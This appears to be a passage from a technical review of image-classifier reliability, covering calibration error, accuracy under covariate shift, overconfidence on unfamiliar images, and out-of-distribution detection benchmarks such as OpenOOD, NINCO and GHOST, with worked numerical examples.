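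Part of the measured rise in ECE can be an artefact of estimating each bin's accuracy from a limited number of images. These estimates are noisiest when the true accuracy is near 50%, and covariate shift often moves accuracy towards that level. With 100 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.017 if it were 95% accurate in every bin, and about 0.040 if it were 50% accurate. The effect is small next to an ECE of 0.288, but it matters when the ECEs of two good classifiers differ by 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that changing the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE within a family of models.

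Hekler and colleagues found that current designs are underconfident. On ordinary photographs, ConvNeXt's mean confidence was about nine points below its accuracy. If a mild change in the images lowered its accuracy by nine points but left its confidence alone, the average gap would disappear and the classifier would look better calibrated. If temperature scaling on ordinary photographs had already closed the gap, the same change would leave the classifier overconfident. An engineer who expects the images to change may therefore not want to correct underconfidence fully.

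Good calibration can also matter less than accuracy when a classifier can refer doubtful images to a person. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared two networks from one family, one with an error rate lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate network did better overall, counting both mistakes and referrals, as long as it referred no more than 70% of the images. This is only one way of weighing mistakes against referrals, and differences in ECE under strong distortion can be far larger than 0.009.

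### Accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on changed ones

Accuracy varies a great deal between classifiers and between tests, but the relation between familiar and changed images is often remarkably regular. For the second ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues fitted this line, in percentages:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Classifiers that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old set should score 46.4%, 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one. If every classifier followed the formula exactly, the correlation would be perfect, even though each of these three would lose between 11 and 14 points. A strong correlation means that old scores predict new ones, even if the two are not equal.

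*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely this holds. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, and network size, training length and the amount of training data also varied. Most of these choices moved a classifier along the line instead of off it. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted images that the line accounts for.

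| Training images | Changed images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, from ImageNet's photographs | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, network pretrained on ImageNet | New sites | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, network trained from scratch | New sites | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise added | 0.44 |

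The points fit a line most closely when both accuracies are on a *probit* scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such a line. Every classifier has a skill $s$, and every image has a difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the chance of a correct label is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$, then

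$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

Suppose a new test set is harder, with a larger $\mu$ but the same $\sigma$, so that the right-hand side falls by 0.5 for every classifier. An accuracy of 69.1% on the old set then falls to 50.0%, 84.1% falls to 69.1%, and 93.3% falls to 84.1%. The classifiers keep their order, and the better ones lose fewer percentage points, as they did on the real test sets. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that all classifiers find the same images difficult, and this assumption would be false if they relied on different shortcuts.

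Miller and colleagues derive a similar line by modelling two classes as clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The change in the images multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and also shifts their centres in a random direction. With enough dimensions, this shift hardly matters, because it is almost at right angles to the one direction that a linear classifier uses. The line then has a slope of $\alpha / \gamma$ on the probit scale. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and one of 80% to 72.2%.

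### Where the line breaks

Under this model, the linear relationship can fail if a change alters the *pattern* of variation in the images as well as its amount. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. Miller and colleagues therefore added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10's images, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as the model predicts.

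The worst exception was detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was absent from training. The hospitals differed in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Making strong random changes to the training images reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

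Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images can even be less accurate on changed ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the class, can be enough to produce this negative correlation. Shortcuts can contribute because they tend to crowd out the more complex features that do define the class. When this happens, choosing the classifier with the best ordinary test score would make performance on changed images worse.

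An engineer needs labels to find out which case applies, and labelled images from a new setting are often scarce. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) studies a way to estimate accuracy without those labels, using how often two classifiers give the same answer. If agreement on familiar and changed images follows nearly the same line as accuracy does, the engineer can use agreement to estimate accuracy on the changed images. Comparing that estimate with the classifier's mean confidence would reveal overconfidence like that in the fog example. The method is least useful when agreement and accuracy don't follow this pattern.

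### Are the test images new to a network trained on the web?

All these tests assume that we know which images are familiar. That is reasonable for a network trained only on ImageNet, but less clearly so for one pretrained on web images, which may include the test photographs or very similar ones. Barbu and colleagues tried to prepare for this by adding a one-pixel red border to every ObjectNet image. The border must be removed before testing a classifier, and anyone who finds it on an image in a training set knows that the image has leaked.

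Pretraining changes how accuracy on familiar images relates to accuracy on changed images for some datasets but not others. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images. Both accuracies rose, but they followed the same linear relationship as in networks trained from scratch. On camera-trap images, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs, taken from many angles, may have prepared the networks for new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

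They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, which is possible because ImageNet covers the same classes. Nothing in the networks' training favoured the old CIFAR-10 test set over a re-collected one. The drop from the old set to the new one shrank but didn't disappear. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from fitting peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images and partly from the new images being harder for networks.

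CLIP is the best-known example of a network whose test images may not be new to it. It does unusually well on changed versions of ImageNet, but its training set, taken from the web, is so large that it could contain close matches to many of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether such matches explain CLIP's performance by removing the web images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. After that, CLIP's training images were no closer to the test images than those of a network trained on ImageNet.

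CLIP models trained on the reduced set lost little accuracy. They still did far better on the changed images than ImageNet-trained networks with matching performance, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. But removing the nearest neighbours of particular test images doesn't remove a whole style. A web collection with no picture close to a given sketch of a cat may still contain thousands of other sketches, including some of cats. For a network trained on such a collection, a test set of sketches would contain new images but little covariate shift.

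## Why can a classifier be confident about something it has never seen?

Training rewards a classifier only for labelling the known classes correctly, so a classifier of cats and dogs needs features whose values differ between the two. The training set contains no airplanes, so training doesn't constrain the values of those features for an airplane. They could be close to zero, or higher than for any cat. Li and colleagues argue that this problem comes from the training task itself, so a better formula for the score can't remove it.

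### An airplane with too much evidence for "cat"

Suppose the cat-dog classifier has a single feature $f$, with a weight of 1 for cat and −1 for dog, and no constants. The logits are $f$ and $-f$, so they differ by $2f$, and the probability of "cat" is

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + e^{-f}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2f}}$$

The feature responds to pointed shapes. It is 1 for a typical cat and −1 for a typical dog, which gives a confidence of 0.88 for both. An airplane has a pointed nose, wings and tail, and scores 5, so the classifier labels it a cat with a confidence of 0.99995. If these confidences were read as probabilities of being correct, the chance of error would be about 12% for the cat and one in 22,000 for the airplane.

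More photographs of cats and dogs wouldn't correct this, because the classifier can label every cat and dog correctly even if airplanes have a value of 5. Further training could even make it worse. Doubling the weights raises the confidence for a typical cat from 0.88 to 0.98, which lowers the training loss, but it also doubles the airplane's lead.

Using the maximum logit instead of confidence doesn't help, because it is 5 for the airplane and 1 for the cat. The Mahalanobis score would flag this airplane because its value of 5 is far from both class averages, but it would miss an airplane with a value of 1.

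The airplane could just as easily have scored 0, which would give a confidence of 0.5. The argument therefore proves that a classifier can be confident about an unknown object, but not that it usually is.

Li and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real network by training a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of test images from these classes correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

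Dogs are near OOD for this network, but the problem also occurs with images that look much less like the known classes. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about close-up photographs of striped textures as about ImageNet's own photographs. ImageNet's classes include zebras and tigers, so stripes probably help tell its classes apart.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would make a network confident. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly made random changes to images and kept the image with the highest network confidence so far for each class.

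In one version, the algorithm changed pixels individually, which produced something like television static. In the other, it changed a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns. People had already made recognisable pictures with such formulas by repeatedly choosing the results they liked. The researchers therefore hoped the search would produce recognisable objects too, but it mostly didn't.

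| Network | What the algorithm changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, trained on handwritten digits | Individual pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, trained on handwritten digits | Formula for a pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Formula for a pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence for the patterns was 88.11%, about as high as for natural photographs. Static worked less well, but the search still found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how to change every pixel to raise the confidence. It produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

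The patterns often shared features with the class. The "starfish" image contained the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated such a detail, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. As with the airplane that scored 5, an image can contain more of a learned pattern than any real object does.

Some of the images also depended on chance features of one network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images made for either one, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Averaging three networks of different designs didn't prevent the problem, as the search still found images for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%.

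Nguyen and colleagues then added the images to the training set as an extra class. They did this 15 times for the digit classifier, but each retrained network was still confident about new meaningless images. For the ImageNet classifier, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But that network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with such formulas into the extra class. It had apparently learned to detect how the images were made rather than whether they showed anything.

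Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later found the same weakness in newer networks and reduced it with a different kind of training. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they started from smoothed noise and searched for small changes that raised the confidence. The table gives the mean confidence of three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The first had ordinary training. The second was also trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes for noise images, and the third to do so for the most confidently labelled images found near each noise image.

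| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise changed to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise lowered the network's confidence on noise, but not on slightly altered noise. The more demanding training lowered it on both and left the error rate on CIFAR-10 about the same. It also lowered confidence on photographs of house numbers, but mean confidence on the objects and animals in CIFAR-100 was the same as with ordinary training. Training can therefore stop a network from being confident about meaningless images without making it less confident about real objects from classes it was not trained on.

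Like the earlier search for a few sufficient pixels, these searches found images that received high confidence without containing a recognisable object. None measured how often a camera would produce such an image.

### Scaling an image until confidence approaches 1

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence far from the training images is unavoidable for a large family of networks. The units in these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers can be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with the usual kinds of pooling.

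Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within region $r$, the list of logits is $V_r x + a_r$, where the table of weights $V_r$ has one row per class and $a_r$ is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no $V_r$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

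$$p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

and $p_k(\alpha x)$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. Here $\alpha x$ is the image with every pixel value multiplied by $\alpha$. "Almost every" excludes only a negligible set of inputs, such as those for which two classes tie exactly.

The proof has four steps.

1. Each ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants. There are finitely many patterns, and so finitely many regions.
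2. Multiplying an image by larger and larger factors moves it along a straight line away from the all-zero image. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line can't leave one and enter it again later. The line must therefore end up in one region and stay there.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The rows of $V_r$ all differ, so for almost every image one class has a higher rate than all the others.
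4. That class's lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

For example, suppose the logits along one such line are $0.3\alpha - 1$ for cat and $0.1\alpha + 2$ for dog. The classifier labels the original image, at $\alpha = 1$, "dog" with confidence 0.94. At $\alpha = 15$ the two logits are equal and confidence is 0.5. At $\alpha = 50$ the label is "cat" with confidence 0.999. Temperature scaling only delays this, because dividing the logits by 2 halves cat's lead but the lead still grows with $\alpha$.

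The condition on the rows is weak. It fails in a region where every unit of some layer is off, because the logits there are constant, but Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that this happens in all the regions that extend to infinity. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a related result, that very wide, fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin.

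The choice of ReLU matters more. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that results of this kind don't automatically extend to the smooth functions many networks use, although a network they tested with one such function, GELU, also diverged in both directions. The proof doesn't cover transformers either, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another and so aren't linear within a region. Not every classifier has to behave this way. Hein and colleagues prove that in a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from those examples.

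### Pixel values can't grow without limit

A pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.5 can double but can't become 50 times brighter. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it can scale pixels past this limit and produce images no camera could take. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the objection.

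Hein and colleagues partly answered the objection with an experiment. They scaled random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then moved all the pixel values back into the valid range. Every classifier with ordinary training still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

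These images are valid, but a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks. The experiment adds to the evidence from meaningless images but doesn't extend the theorem to photographs, and a photograph of an unknown animal is no brighter than one of a known animal.

### Predictions often drift towards a constant

Within the valid range, confidence often falls as images become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe this as a shift towards the *optimal constant solution*, the set of probabilities that would give the lowest training loss if the classifier had to give the same probabilities for every image. Each class's probability is its share of the training set, so with ten equally common classes, each gets 0.1.

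They tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, under covariate shift, including distorted CIFAR-10 pictures and sketches of ImageNet classes. To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, they trained a simple classifier to tell the set apart from the training images. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant solution.

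In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weights of a trained layer respond strongly to a limited set of feature combinations, the ones common in training images. Unfamiliar images fit those combinations less well, so their features shrink from layer to layer, and the network's constants increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that the constants alone give roughly the optimal constant solution. This shrinking resembles the smaller feature norms for unknown classes in small networks, an effect that didn't hold consistently in larger ones.

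Suppose blur reduces a cat's value in the one-feature classifier from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The classifier's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and then to 0.55, close to the constant solution, which is 0.5 when the training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs. If three quarters of the training images had been cats, the constant solution would give "cat" a probability of 0.75, and confidence on very unfamiliar images would drift towards that instead. Drifting towards the constant solution therefore leads to low confidence only if no class dominates the training set.

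Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits made the features larger and moved the predictions away from the constant. A kind of speckled noise did the same in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Both exceptions fit the airplane example, because an unfamiliar image can strengthen a learned pattern as well as weaken it.

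#### How both results can hold

The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes confidence far along a straight line, beyond the range of valid images. Confidence can fall before then, as it did between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 15$ in the example. The drift, by contrast, is a tendency among images that people might collect or distort. Kang and colleagues also prove a version of the shrinking effect for simplified ReLU networks, but their proof limits the length of every input, which excludes unlimited scaling.

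The drift is also an average over many images, so confidence can still be high on some of them. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, mean confidence was 0.949 on test images and 0.825 on noise, but a search near the noise images raised the mean to 1.000. The 0.825 is lower than for familiar images, as expected from the drift, but it is still far from 0.1, so a network can move towards the constant and remain much too confident.

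Even if an ordinary classifier's output drifted all the way to the constant solution, it wouldn't answer "none of these", because that solution covers only the known classes. Kang and colleagues instead trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. The test images still belonged to known classes, so the test measured abstention under covariate shift, not detection of unknown objects.

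### No detector can promise to beat chance

Replacing confidence with another score would not reliably detect every kind of unknown image. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this for any detector that reduces one image at a time to a single score. If different images can share a score, the detector does no better than random guessing on some distributions other than the training distribution, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the training distribution.

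The proof keeps the scores the same and changes the images behind them. Suppose that the familiar source produces only four images.

| Image | Score | Share of the familiar source | Share of the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| B | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| C | 0.6 | 25% | 50% |
| D | 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

Half the images from each source score 0.9 and half score 0.6, so every threshold accepts the same share of both, and the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who looked at a large batch of images could notice that B and D never appear, but a detector that scores one image at a time can't detect this.

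A and C are ordinary training images, so nobody would want to reject them. But the scores would match just as well if the new source produced equal numbers of airplanes scoring 0.9 and wolves scoring 0.6. Nothing in a classifier's training prevents its confidence scores from matching in this way.

Some detectors may still work in practice despite this result. If the unknown images could never have come from the familiar source, a detector with the exact probability of every image under that source would give them a probability of zero and separate them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that some errors are unavoidable if the sources overlap. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could show either a dog or a wolf.

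Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that generative models, which estimate the probability of an image, might be harder to fool. Later generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, so using low probability to detect novel images worked worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated probabilities, because no one would expect a source of animal and vehicle images to produce a house number.

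Li and colleagues object that even a correct probability estimate can be the wrong quantity to use. In their example, familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each number by its true probability under the familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 0.92, because a number like −3 is rare among familiar numbers but rarer still among novel ones. Choosing this rule requires knowing that novel numbers tend to be higher. Because the two curves overlap, the example doesn't contradict the case in which exact probabilities separate the sources perfectly.

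In practice, then, an engineer has to assume something about which unknown images will occur, and a detector can work well when that assumption is right. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unseen". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but had trouble with hamsters and mice. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the classes, which they measured by comparing the class names with a language model. The model may have rated "mouse" as similar to "keyboard" because the word also names a computer device, but a mouse also looks more like a porcupine than like a cup.

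## Does low confidence reliably mark objects of unknown classes?

A classifier has no "none of these" label, so engineers often treat low confidence as a sign that an image shows an unknown object. This sign is useful if unknown objects usually get lower confidence than known ones and few other things lower confidence. Training guarantees neither condition. In the earlier example, an airplane had more evidence for "cat" than any cat did. Researchers have therefore had to measure both.

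### The standard test

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for these experiments. They trained a classifier in the standard way, then gave it test images from its own dataset and images from a different one. They scored each image by the classifier's confidence (MSP) and calculated the AUROC for telling the two sets apart. Their method has become the baseline for new detectors.

| Training images | Images from elsewhere | AUROC | Mean confidence on the images from elsewhere |
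|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The ranking was useful even where the confidence was far too high to believe, as it was for the digit classifier and random noise.

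Hendrycks and Gimpel also used confidence to find mistakes on known classes. The AUROC for separating correct labels from wrong ones was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Mean confidence on the mislabelled images was 0.80 and 0.66 respectively, slightly higher than on the scenes. Low confidence can therefore mean that the classifier has mislabelled a known object, and a threshold that rejects most of the scenes will also reject many of these mistakes.

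Photographs of scenes differ from CIFAR-10's pictures in subject, but they were also collected by different people in a different way, and a detector may respond to that difference instead of to the unknown class. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, suggests that this could make tests with images from another dataset easier than tests with unknown classes from the same dataset, though he knew of no systematic comparison.

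### Near and far unknown classes

*OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests, partly addresses this by sorting the unknown images into two groups. Its near-OOD sets differ from the training images only in their classes. Its far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style, so a detector that does better on them may be responding to the style, the greater difference in classes, or both.

The larger second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet and adds a "full-spectrum" test that measures detection together with accuracy under covariate shift. A detector that rejects every cartoon cat along with the airplanes should do badly on this test, but the ordinary test would miss the problem because it contains no cartoon cats.

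*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best near-OOD results on the ImageNet benchmark. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its method's AUROC was 0.81 on near-OOD images and 0.91 on far-OOD images. With Swin-T, another transformer, the figures were 0.85 and 0.91.

GHOST divides the maximum logit by a measure of how unusual the features are for the class that the classifier has picked:

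$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_c z_c}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_j \frac{|f_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}|}{\sigma_{c,j}}$$

Here $\mu_{c,j}$ and $\sigma_{c,j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over correctly labelled training images of the predicted class. If two images have a maximum logit of 6, but $s$ is 300 for one and 600 for the other, their scores are 0.02 and 0.01.

The table compares GHOST with simpler scores on MAE-H, a large transformer trained only on ImageNet. The easier and harder sets are the ones Vaze and colleagues selected, and NINCO is the collection that excludes ImageNet's classes. OpenImage-O comes from a public image database.

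| Unknown images | MSP: AUROC | MSP: FPR95 | Maximum logit: AUROC | Maximum logit: FPR95 | GHOST: AUROC | GHOST: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set | 0.80 | 65% | 0.75 | 63% | 0.84 | 58% |
| Harder set | 0.75 | 75% | 0.71 | 74% | 0.81 | 62% |
| NINCO | 0.83 | 65% | 0.79 | 62% | 0.91 | 47% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.87 | 52% | 0.82 | 49% | 0.95 | 26% |

Ordinary confidence ranks a known object above an unknown one in 75% to 87% of pairs. That is far better than chance, but a threshold that keeps 95% of the known objects also accepts at least half of the unknown ones. MSP has a higher AUROC than the maximum logit in every row but a slightly worse FPR95.

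Which score works better also depends on the network. Dietterich and Guyer found the maximum logit slightly better than MSP by AUROC, the opposite of the result for MAE-H. More elaborate scores can vary much more between networks. NNGuide, which led OpenOOD's ImageNet leaderboard when Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote their paper, had an AUROC on NINCO of 0.74 with the large network ConvNeXtV2-H but only 0.55 with MAE-H.

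### Known objects hidden among the unknown ones

Some of the errors in these tests may be correct responses to images wrongly labeled "unknown". If a set of "unknown" images includes a photograph of a dog, a classifier trained on dogs should be confident about it, but the test counts that confidence as a failure.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if the hidden known objects score like ordinary ID images. They then rank below a random ID image half the time. If they make up a share $c$ of the unknown set,

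$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + c \times 0.5$$

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.82 if 20% of the supposedly unknown test images contained known objects, and 0.74 if 40% did. This contamination also raises FPR95. If the detector accepts 30% of the truly unknown images and 95% of the known ones, its measured FPR95 with 20% contamination is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95%, or 43%.

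The audit of the easier and harder sets found that more than 40% of their images overlap with ImageNet's classes. The formula would limit detectors to a score of 0.80 at most, but Dietterich and Guyer measured 0.818 on the easier set, and GHOST reached 0.84. Detectors must therefore give many of the overlapping images lower scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the known object is small or in the background. The contamination still makes these two sets a poor guide to how often detectors fail. It can also favour a worse detector, because mistakenly rejecting a known object counts as a success.

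Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO so that known objects would no longer count as undetected unknown ones. They conclude in *In or Out?* (2023) that, with this error removed, many detectors work better than earlier results suggested. They also found that most methods are unreliable when combined with an arbitrary classifier, and that many combinations failed even simple checks. NNGuide's results with two different networks fit that finding.

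According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its makers inspected every image to confirm that none contained an ImageNet object. ImageNet-OOD, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, is also hand-checked but larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, a much broader version of ImageNet, so their style should be closer to that of ImageNet's photographs than the style of images from an unrelated source.

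It is hard to check by hand that an image shows none of 1,000 known classes. An earlier team of experts reviewed ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and marked 474 as showing no ImageNet class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* re-examined those 474 and found a valid ImageNet object in 197 (42%).

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses the reverse kind of contamination, unknown objects that people had wrongly labelled as known. For example, one "electric ray" in the validation set is really a fish called a Denison barb. Two annotators examined 2,597 doubtful images using reverse image searches, a language model's descriptions, and pictures of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept 655 images as clearly unknown. These are only 1.3% of the validation set, too few to have distorted earlier results much, but they are a demanding test because they were collected in the same way as the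 known objects.

### Close relatives of the known classes

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares several sets of unknown objects on EVA02-L, the strongest network it tests, using the best of 21 detection scores for each set. The FPR95 on its own 655 images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO and 1.3 times as high as on ImageNet-OOD. The images were included because people had mistaken them for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a species from the same genus. They therefore show how detectors do on the hardest unknown objects, not on typical ones.

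In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues varied how closely unknown species were related to known ones. They trained one classifier on 745 species of birds and another on 1,501 species of insects, then grouped thousands of other species by their distance from the nearest known relative. At distance 1, the unknown species belongs to the same genus as a known species. At distance 4, it belongs to the same taxonomic class, so it is still a bird or an insect, and at distance 7 it isn't an animal. They trained both networks from scratch because a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have learned about the "unknown" animals.

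Unknown species from a known genus were the hardest to detect. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, so in nearly a third of pairs of one known and one new bird species, the new species scored higher. Lang and colleagues call this the *familiarity trap*, in which an unknown object shares so many features with a known class that the classifier confidently assigns it to that class. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this, since the object has almost all the familiar features.

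Detection generally improved with distance but got worse between distance 6 and distance 7, where the unknown images showed plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that this happened because plants appear in the background of many training photographs, so a picture of a shrub resembles a bird classifier's training images even though it contains no bird. If they are right, detection depends on how similar an unknown image is to anything in the training images, including the parts that the labels don't describe.

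Taxonomic distance is also an imperfect guide to appearance. A hoverfly looks like a wasp, but the two belong to different orders of insects. Such lookalikes may blur the relationship between taxonomic distance and the difficulty of detecting unknown species, but they can't explain why unknown species from the same genus as known ones were so hard to detect.

### Other reasons for low and high confidence

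Errors also have causes other than closeness. Li and colleagues looked for images where uncertainty about which known label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any of the known labels is right.

Many ImageNet photographs show more than one known class. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor fits at least three labels, and a classifier that spreads its probability over them has low confidence, even though it recognises everything in the picture. Li and colleagues used people's annotations to pick out such photographs and tested five networks on them, from a small ResNet to a very large transformer. Confidence was considerably lower than on other ImageNet images, and it separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6, not much better than chance.

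The AUROC of 0.6 was computed with the known images most likely to get low confidence, not all of them, so it is bound to understate the detector's overall performance. But it helps explain the false alarms. A detector that rejects the 5% of ImageNet images with the lowest confidence will reject many that are simply crowded.

ImageNet classifiers make the opposite error on the striped textures, which they label with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit, energy and other scores based on the logits did no better than MSP on these images, but they had chosen an unusually difficult kind of texture. Some of the photographs may also show part of a zebra or a tiger, in which case high confidence would be correct. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment, where they trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. When the network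 called a dog a truck, its confidence was nearly the same as for real trucks.

A broader test covered 14 networks and three collections of unknown images: ImageNet-OOD, Textures, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The average FPR95 of MSP was 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) were also above 60%. A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so detectors using these scores do better than chance, but they still accept most of the unknown objects as known.

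### How much do the features reveal?

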